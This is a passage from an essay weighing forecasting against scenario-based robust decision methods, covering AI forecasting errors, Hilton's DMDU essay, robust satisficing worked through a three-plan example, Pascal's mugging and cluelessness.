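| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on the same technology improving faster than people expected, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The forecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to be removing at least thirty times as much as they were.

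Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what company leaders promised within six months took between six and eighteen months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd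 had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

The ranking needs some care because the most bullish people will look best in a period of rapid progress, and AI company leaders have commercial reasons to be bullish whatever the evidence. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

These results suggest that Hilton's claim needs revising more than they confirm it. The forecasters went wrong over one to three years, well inside the range where Hilton thought forecasting worked, whereas the nuclear specialists did tolerably well over 25 years. A forecast's time span seems to matter less than whether its subject is changing in familiar ways. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. Some of the experts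 Alexander spoke to denied that there was any problem to explain.

Ordinary forecasts have become cheap. Alexander reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which used to require weeks of work by an expensive team. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots in the latest contest, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Planners, however, usually need to know what will happen *if* they adopt a policy. About a year before that contest, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

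### The record of the alternatives

People who distrust forecasts sometimes prefer scenarios. One well-known scenario, *AI 2027*, describes in detail how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. The scenario therefore overestimated the pace of progress, which most forecasters had underestimated. But it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion for September 2026 when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the scenario only because they had included concrete predictions in it, which scenario planners in Hilton's sense usually avoid.

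In an August 2021 comment on the essay, Linch Zhang asked for evidence that the US military was unusually good at managing risk, and offered to accept a track record, expert interviews or "literally anything". Zhang said it felt wrong to recommend an institution's methods without arguing that they were good.

Hilton first narrowed the claim, noting that the essay had credited the DMDU community, including the military, with making good plans under uncertainty, and industry with managing risk. Hilton said there was "zero empirical historical evidence" that DMDU tools had worked well for the military, but thought the theoretical case was strong. Hilton had also been impressed by British counter-terrorism officials, and recalled that Nassim Taleb, in *The Black Swan*, had admired how military people thought about uncertainty. Hilton added that the military has reason to plan well and can test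 ideas in the field, though perverse incentives might undermine this. Hilton called all this "pretty weak evidence", but still thought the military was a sensible place to look for ideas.

That answer is candid, and it leaves the essay's comparison resting on very different evidence for each side. Tetlock's forecasters have been scored, and some of the scores are bad. The people Taleb and Hilton admire might plan well with or without DMDU tools, and an army can learn little from field tests about disasters that have never happened.

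Robust decision making, the RAND method of testing plans against many simulated futures, is difficult to evaluate because only one future happens, and nobody can rerun it with a different plan. The Thames flood plan has the same problem. Only one rate of sea-level rise will occur, and if London stays dry, a simpler plan might have kept it dry too. In a 2024 introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting, written for effective altruists and forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke calls the rigorous evaluation of foresight tools "a major research gap". Cooke explains that without concrete predictions, there are few ways to tell a good tool from a bad one. People also act on what they foresee, so a warning that leads them to prevent a harm will look mistaken.

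Researchers might be able to compare forecasting and scenario planning directly by using a game. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study whether AI can predict the effects of a decision, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They could also give forecasters and scenario planners the same saved position and see whose plans worked in more of the possible futures, although a game is far simpler than the world.

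### Why professionals avoid forecasts

If the tools have no track record, the main argument for them is that serious institutions use them. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, questioned that argument in September 2020. Sempere wrote that the idea that the best way to maximise expected utility is to avoid thinking in probabilities "just sounds really suspicious". Sempere suggested that professionals might have given up forecasts because declining to forecast is easier and protects them from accusations of being overconfident or clueless, and only later found a theory to justify doing so. One of Sempere's examples was a model from the consultancy Deloitte, whose authors refused to give a confidence interval when contacted.

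Some details of the forecasting projects fit this suspicion. Tetlock promised the experts of 1988 and 1997 anonymity to ease their fear of professional embarrassment. The British government's own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, also has officials, diplomats and academics submit their forecasts anonymously, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. An exploratory model protects people in a different way, since no single event can prove it wrong.

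Even so, people can adopt a good method for a bad reason, so Sempere's suspicion weakens the inference from "professionals do this" to "this works" but is not evidence that the tools fail. Sempere's change of mind that November leaves the original question open, because the noisy charity calculation Sempere cited is a reason to distrust expected value calculations but is irrelevant to why professionals avoid forecasts.

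Hilton later offered a kinder explanation in a forum comment, posting as weeatquince. Governments and other organisations do study the future, Hilton argued, but with different tools, such as horizon scanning, scenario planning and trend mapping. Tetlock-style forecasting is the easiest to test, which appeals to effective altruists who want everything to be measurable. The other tools were developed over decades to suit decision makers, who care more about usefulness. Hilton concluded that effective altruists overrate forecasting "a lot" and that everyone else underrates it "a bit". Hilton thus concedes that forecasting has better evidence behind it, and relies on the judgement of the people who use the other tools to justify them.

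Cooke's introduction, which Sempere edited, makes a fuller case for looking beyond forecasts. Disaster researchers divide a risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerabilities, their capacity to adapt and the response. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard, and how many people it kills depends on how the village was built, whether anyone gave a warning and how quickly help arrives. Cooke says forecasters tend to treat catastrophes as chance events that affect all people alike. Nobody can work out which of the other parts of a risk to fix from the probability of a disaster alone, even if it is accurate.

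Cooke also describes Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when a system's parts affect one another quickly and in many ways, small faults will eventually combine into a disaster no one could have identified beforehand. Perrow's remedies include simplifying the system and adding slack, neither of which requires a forecast. Critics call the theory vague and hard to test, and much of foresight has the same problem.

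Cooke recommends combining forecasting with plans built to survive every scenario, rather than replacing it. Superforecasters have been extremely successful on yes-or-no questions over short periods, and a plan built to survive every scenario wastes opportunities when conditions are stable. The few foresight methods with positive studies, according to Cooke, are Delphi-based horizon scanning and the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss emerging issues and vote on how large their effects will be and how likely those effects are by a certain date. The alternatives with the best evidence therefore still depend on judgements of probability.

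## Whether the alternative methods can do without probabilities

The methods with the best evidence still use judgements of probability, but Hilton's most ambitious claim was about methods that don't. In the 2020 essay, posted under the username weeatquince, Hilton called cluelessness and Pascal's mugging "non-problems" and expected both to disappear once people used other ways of deciding.

Hilton illustrates cluelessness about an act's long-run effects with an example in which you talk to a friend, who therefore goes home five minutes late and meets a future spouse. A distant descendant of the couple is the next Einstein or the next Hitler. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use advanced technology to cause infinite suffering if you refuse. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, so expected value reasoning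 implies that you should hand over the wallet. Hilton repeatedly tried to explain this puzzle to DMDU experts, but they did not seem to see a problem. Hilton first thought the explanation was at fault, but later decided that the puzzle troubles only people who have no way of making decisions other than expected value.

### What *Heuristics for clueless agents* supports

On cluelessness, Hilton relies mainly on *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020), a paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. It addresses two problems for people who care about the unknowable long-term effects of everyday choices. They may be unable to decide anything, or may have to put unreasonable effort into deciding. Thorstad and Mogensen reject existing solutions to both problems and argue that people can often decide rationally by using heuristics, rules that simplify or ignore information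 about the distant future.

According to Hilton, the paper concludes that the only solutions are ways of deciding that don't involve calculating expected values. This is broadly right, but Thorstad and Mogensen are writing about ordinary decisions, and they say only that heuristics are "often" rational. A foundation choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention is not making an ordinary decision, and it can hardly ignore long-term effects when they are its reason for giving.

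Their solution also relies on distinguishing procedural rationality (deciding sensibly) from substantive rationality (making the right choice). Someone can decide sensibly without knowing which option is best, so the paralysis may go away while the cluelessness remains. Hilton describes calling cluelessness a non-problem as "a tiny step further" than the paper, but the step is large, because Thorstad and Mogensen offer a way to decide despite the problem, whereas Hilton denies that it exists.

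A later forum post, *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, questions even the paper's more modest claim. Common-sense morality may often lead to unexpectedly good outcomes, as Holden Karnofsky has suggested, but it is unclear why a rule that works well for everyday surprises should also work at the scale longtermists care about.

### Equal probabilities in disguise

Andreas Mogensen commented on Hilton's essay nine days after it appeared. He thought the DMDU community's ideas deserved attention, partly because they appeal to people close to practical decisions. But he objected that measures of robustness may implicitly bring in probabilities, and that wanting a robust plan does not explain why anyone should settle for one that is good enough.

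Both objections concern robust satisficing, the search for a plan that is good enough in as many scenarios as possible. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends it as an alternative to maximising expected value when uncertainty is severe. In an invented example, three plans have the following payoffs, and any payoff of 20 or more is good enough.

| Plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average | Scenarios passed |
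|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| Y | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 40 | 40 | 28.3 | 2 |

If the scenarios are equally likely, X has the highest expected value. A robust satisficer chooses Y, which passes in every scenario. But someone could reach the same choice by giving each scenario a probability of one third, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and maximising the expected score. X then scores 1/3, Y scores 1 and Z scores 2/3. In 1972, the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noticed this equivalence in their own measure of robustness.

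The equivalence does not weaken the case for Y, because a plan that passes in every scenario ranks first whatever the probabilities. It matters when no plan passes in all of them. If only X and Z are available, Z wins by two scenarios to one. Now suppose an analyst splits the first scenario into four versions that differ only in details that don't affect the payoffs. X then passes in four of the six scenarios and Z in two, so the planner switches to X without having learnt anything about the world. The split has in effect raised the probability of X's one good future from one third to two thirds. The planner could reply that the four versions should count as one scenario, but would then need some idea of how much weight that scenario deserves.

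Hilton, replying as weeatquince, accepted Mogensen's point about probabilities. Hilton wrote that any decision tool contains them implicitly or explicitly, and that planners who use scenarios could be treating every scenario as reasonably likely, or even equally likely. The RAND method, Hilton said, was meant to avoid the traps of expected value calculations, such as changing a plan drastically because of a speculative estimate. This claim is more modest than the essay's and easier to defend. In the example, robust satisficing stops the planner from betting everything on X.

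### Counting probability assignments

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) develop the two objections in *Tough enough?*, after discussions with Hilton and with Robert Lempert, who led the development of robust decision making at RAND. One of their examples is Robalino and Lempert's study of whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology. Robalino and Lempert simulated a population of energy users, selected 1,611 plausible combinations of the uncertain quantities, and compared policies by their regret in each future. They also mapped which policy did better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from classical assumptions. The combined policy did better when both probabilities were moderate or large. An official can use this map without knowing either probability exactly, but needs a rough idea of both.

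Planners can therefore test a plan against many assignments of probabilities as well as many scenarios, which Mogensen and Thorstad find appealing. The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value, but the plan that is best on that guess might be catastrophic on other assignments that the evidence also allows. Ranking plans by their lowest expected value judges each plan only by its most pessimistic assignment. It seems better to choose a plan that does well on most of the plausible assignments, but this requires a way to measure "most".

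Starr's domain criterion, which Lempert has cited as an inspiration, provides one. The planner gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and chooses the plan that has the highest expected value under the largest share of them. If *p* is the probability of the first scenario, the expected values in the example are:

- X: 120*p*
- Y: 30
- Z: 40 − 35*p*

X beats Z when *p* is above 40/155, or about 0.258. The possible assignments form a triangle, and those with *p* above 0.258 form a smaller triangle with (1 − 0.258)² of the area, or about 55%. Z is best in the remaining 45%. Y is never best, because it beats X only when *p* is below 0.25 and beats Z only when *p* is above about 0.286. Under Starr's criterion, the planner therefore chooses X. A robust satisficer would instead choose the plan whose expected value reaches 20 under the largest share of assignments. That plan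 is Y, which reaches 20 under all of them, compared with 82% for Z and 69% for X.

Both planners face an objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. If they give each assignment a probability of being correct, they can average the assignments into one. With equal weights, the average in this example is one third for each scenario, the kind of precise figure that people facing deep uncertainty say they cannot give.

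Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights may not be probabilities, since they are only if exactly one of the assignments is correct. Some philosophers hold that when the evidence is incomplete, even an ideal reasoner would have imprecise opinions, so no single assignment is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because DMDU writers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there are true ones. The reply also doesn't help planners who count scenarios, as they usually do in robust decision making, because exactly one scenario will come true.

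### Why settle for good enough

Hilton admitted not knowing why a concern for robustness should lead to satisficing, and wondered whether some of the hostility to optimising was rhetoric and a wish to be different. Hilton also suggested that satisficing might work like a margin of safety. Engineers design a bridge to hold many times the load they expect, which also protects it against problems they have not thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a similar argument, that a plan which is satisfactory in every scenario people can imagine is more likely to avoid disaster in the ones they cannot, but are not sure they endorse it.

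Their own answer comes from voting theory. They treat each probability assignment as a voter. Starr's criterion is then like plurality voting, in which each voter backs one favourite, and robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter backs every acceptable candidate. Plurality voting is known to go wrong when similar options split the vote. If 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if there are two versions of the subsidy and the 60% split evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40%.

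The same thing can happen in the three-plan example. Suppose two near copies of X, with values (120, 1, 0) and (120, 0, 1), replace it. Each is best under about 28% of assignments, so Z wins with 44%, although Z is no better than before. Planners can always divide a policy into variants, so a rule whose result depends on how they divide it is a poor guide.

Approval voting avoids this problem only if the standard for approval is fixed, and in robust decision making analysts usually set it by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best one available. Suppose a regret of up to 20 is acceptable. If Y and Z are the only plans, Y passes in all three scenarios and Z in two. Once X is available, Y falls 90 short in the first scenario, so Y and Z tie on two passes each, even though X itself passes in only one scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They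 add that a catastrophe is bad by an absolute standard. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could stop it, every available policy might have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

This is a good argument for preferring robust satisficing to Starr's criterion, but not for preferring it to every other method. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that a voting method with no threshold might be better than both. A fixed threshold also protects the planner only against arbitrary divisions of the plans, so splitting the first scenario into four still reverses the choice between X and Z. The result also depends heavily on where the planner sets the threshold. At 20, Y passes in every scenario, but at 31 it passes in none and Z wins.

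### Whether robustness defeats the mugger

A commenter called antimonyanthony asked Hilton which tool makes Pascal's mugging a non-problem, and argued that some of the tools strengthen the case for paying. If scenario planners cannot rule out that the mugger is telling the truth, paying is the more robust choice. Under robust satisficing, losing a wallet is tolerable and infinite suffering is not, so paying is acceptable whether or not the mugger is lying, while refusing is acceptable only if he is. A planner could balance this by adding a scenario in which someone punishes people for paying, but the decision would then depend on which far-fetched scenarios the planner included. Removing both scenarios as too unlikely would mean judging their probability.

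In antimonyanthony's view, the obvious repairs also fail:

- **Rounding very small probabilities down to zero** requires a threshold that nobody can justify, and might imply that people should not bother with seatbelts.
- **Declaring enormous harms impossible** is overconfident without a logical or mathematical argument.
- **Refusing to violate common sense** relies on intuitions that are poorly suited to such enormous stakes.

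Hilton's reply gave three options: pay the mugger, repair the expected value calculation, or decide in some other way. Hilton doubted that anyone takes the first option in practice, since few people would send $100 in response to an email from a self-described evil wizard. Repairing the calculation looked very difficult, and Hilton thought common sense could work instead. People can reject a conclusion that would oblige them to give everything to anyone who made such a threat, just as they can reject a proof that 1 + 1 = 3 without finding the error. Hilton conceded that this was not very rigorous, and that most DMDU approaches seemed hard to apply.

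Hilton also suggested that the exact form of a highly uncertain danger is especially hard to predict, so it makes sense to prepare for a whole class of dangers and ignore the particular threat. Hilton called this "flexible evil wizard protection". antimonyanthony found the idea promising but incomplete, since people who would pay in response to the particular threat already agree that it is very unlikely.

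In a footnote to the reply, Hilton worried that the third option had been defined as "everything else", so that it had to contain the solution whatever that turned out to be. This is the reply's main weakness, and because of it the original claim fails as stated. Most people do ignore the mugger, but Hilton did not show that any of the professional methods explains why they are right to do so.

### Cluelessness about malaria nets

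Changing the method does not remove cluelessness either. In a footnote to the essay, Hilton preferred giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, over funding technical AI safety research, because there is good evidence that about £3,000 saves a child's life. Michael St Jules replied that the foundation's work also affects population size, economic growth, technology and future values. These effects may matter more than the lives saved and could be harmful. People's effects on farmed and wild animals add to the uncertainty.

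St Jules also pointed out that showing a donation is robustly better than doing nothing is not enough, because donors are choosing between charities. Even if bed nets pass that test and AI research fails it, bed nets might not be robustly better than AI research. He suspected that people overlook this because they habitually compare each option with doing nothing. He still tentatively endorsed a permissive rule, under which a donation is acceptable if it is robustly better than doing nothing and no alternative is robustly better than it. He also suggested assuming that effects are roughly zero unless someone has good evidence of their size.

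Philosophers and forum writers are still working on versions of that suggestion. Jesse Clifton, who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives some weight to the view that people should set aside reasons they have no idea how to weigh. Clifton thinks this probably means focusing on near-term consequences, for which animal welfare work looks best. Clifton says the view captures common intuitions but is hard to make theoretically satisfying. One difficulty with comparing doing good to building a house one brick at a time is that each brick might knock out others elsewhere.

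The question remains open, and in 2026 *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, such as an original solution to cluelessness. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the judges, doubts that strategies designed to cope with the unforeseen will solve the problem. These strategies might let people act on considerations they have not yet thought of, but their unintended effects could still outweigh the intended ones. The same doubt applies to Hilton's argument about bridges, because a bridge has one main way to fail, whereas an attempt to improve the distant future could do harm in many ways.

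### Simple rules and crude models

The best defence of robust methods in the thread came from Clifton, who offered it as a "brainstormy thought" long after the main discussion. Ideally, you would maximise expected value using the model, with probabilities, that you would write down if you had unlimited time to consider everything you know. In practice you can only write down a much simpler model, and you might easily have chosen a different one. Clifton's argument therefore judges a decision rule by how well its choices perform under the full model, across all the simple models you might have used.

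Optimising may do badly on this test because it exploits what the simple model gets wrong as well as what it gets right. Statisticians call a similar problem overfitting, in which a flexible model fits random noise in the data and then predicts poorly. A related effect in decision theory is the optimiser's curse, in which whoever picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. In the three-plan example, X leads only because of its payoff of 120, and would fall behind Y if the true figure were below 90. Y would still pass in every scenario if all its payoffs were overestimated by 10. A robust satisficer gives up some value when the model is right in return for making fewer bad choices when it is wrong.

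This answers Mogensen's question about satisficing better than the appeal to bridges does. It also fits a remark in *Tough enough?* that simple rules that leave out information can sometimes be more accurate than complex ones. Hilton had cited a similar "less is more" effect in a footnote to the essay. One commenter doubted that unlimited thought would lead to a single correct model. With only current evidence, for example, it might not settle how intensely insects feel or produce a single probability distribution for AI risk.

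Clifton claimed only that robust rules may do better, and nobody in the thread tested this. Researchers could test it by treating a detailed model as the truth, generating many crude versions of it, and comparing the choices that optimisers and satisficers make with each. They would still need probabilities to define the true model and score the choices. On this defence, robust satisficing is a way to get closer to the highest true expected value when the available model is poor. That is compatible with Hilton's position, since he chose not to dispute maximising true expected value as an ideal.
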